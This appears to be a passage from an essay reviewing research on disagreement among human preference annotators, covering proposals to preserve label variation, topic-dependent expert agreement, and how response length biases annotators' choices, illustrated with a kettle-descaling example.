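Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should preserve variation in preference labels as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). Earlier arguments for keeping separate labels were often that doing so improves models. They argue that developers should keep them even if it doesn't, because the labels represent the plurality of human values. They propose recruiting annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, publishing each person's labels, and collecting ratings and comments as well as choices between pairs. They also want datasets to record ties, so that five indifferent annotators can be distinguished from five who disagree.

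In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend first reducing noise through clear instructions, training, pilot studies and short sessions, then placing the task on a scale of subjectivity. On the least subjective tasks, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone made a mistake. Tasks such as classifying an unclear image fall in the middle, and tasks that draw on personal beliefs, such as identifying sexist language, are the most subjective. Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement on tasks towards the subjective end.

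They don't want projects to put agreement above everything else. They describe a study of television violence whose coders agreed closely but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama, which few viewers would have done.

A scale for whole tasks doesn't suit preference labels well, because two answers can differ in several ways at once. If one answer contains a wrong date and the other has an irritating tone, an annotator may choose the first by mistake, because they missed the error, or as a matter of taste, because they disliked the other's tone. The label is the same in both cases, so the scale would have to apply to each difference between the answers.

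Even so, agreement seems to depend on the subject of the prompt. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Kappa was about 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The paper treats the experts' overall agreement of 71.4% as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy. That limit is too low. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match about 85% of the individual labels. Disagreement among the experts therefore can't explain all the errors of a model that is 71.4% accurate.

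The two proposals differ most over labels that nobody can classify as either errors or legitimate variation. Xu and colleagues would keep them, although they admit that telling the two apart remains an unsolved problem. Their word "legitimate" also leaves open who decides, as Plank's "plausible" did. Kraus and Kroll would try to prevent errors before they reach the data, which is sensible but leaves the same question about any remaining disagreement.

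In Kraus and Kroll's own case study, a company had to choose one of two filters for controversial questions, and 80 people judged 50 questions that only the stricter filter would block. The participants disagreed widely about whether the questions called for subjective or value-based answers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21). Kraus and Kroll averaged the responses, which leaned towards yes, and chose the stricter filter. They made no further use of the disagreement, although they had classed it as informative. For such decisions, Xu and colleagues suggest recording the dissenting views alongside the outcome, as courts do.

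### How long should the answer be?

Suppose the prompt is "How do I descale a kettle?" One answer gives the steps in three sentences. The other takes 400 words and also covers hard water, types of descaler and how often to repeat the job. Three of five annotators prefer the long answer, and two prefer the short one.

Three of five annotators might prefer the longer of two answers about descaling a kettle because the prompt doesn't describe the person asking, and they pictured a beginner while the other two pictured someone who wanted a reminder. The three may instead have a habit of choosing long answers, whatever those contain. Or all five may have chosen the answer that would help them most, and the three wanted more detail because they have never descaled a kettle.

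Length can strongly affect which legal documents lawyers prefer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write legal documents at different levels of quality. The better document was nearly always the longer one. The researchers then replaced the weaker documents with versions that were longer than the better ones, and 12 lawyers repeated 300 of their comparisons. They chose the better document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

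The researchers divided the lawyers' original preference into a part linked to length, L, and a remainder, Q. Reversing the lengths should reverse only L:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

L is therefore 13.3 points and Q is 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance. Yang and colleagues caution that the length effect may not all be bias, because the longer versions may also have contained more useful analysis.

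Results from other datasets are mixed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that people preferred longer answers to medical questions even when they were no safer. The preferred answers in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) were only slightly longer on average. In *Cheems* (2025), people tended to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. Averages like these can hide individual habits, because people who always want more detail and people who always want less cancel out. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether preferences should be independent of length, since thorough explanations take more words and users sometimes ask for them.

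More labels on the same pair wouldn't identify the cause of the kettle split, but other data could.

| What researchers could do | If the request was unclear | If some people habitually choose length | If people's needs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the person asking | The split mostly closes | Those people still choose the long answer | The split remains if annotators keep judging for themselves |
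| Pad the short answer with repetition | Few people prefer the padded version | Those people prefer the padded version | Few people prefer the padded version |
| Compare topics each annotator knows well with unfamiliar ones | No steady pattern | Long answers for both | Short answers for familiar topics, long ones for unfamiliar topics |

Annotators may have no settled view, so researchers should also offer "no preference" and "both are fine" as answers, and repeat some pairs later. Habitually choosing the longer response is a bias if annotators were told to choose what best serves the person asking, but not if they were told to report their personal preference.

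Each cause calls for a different response from the developer. If needs differ, the model should adapt to the user. If annotators reward length for its own sake, the developer can correct the scores for length. If the request is unclear, the model could ask how much detail the user wants, though this may lower its score in automated tests. In a benchmark where a language model judges other models' answers, Zhang and colleagues found six underspecified prompts to which some model had replied by asking for clarification. The judge marked that reply as the loser in five of them.
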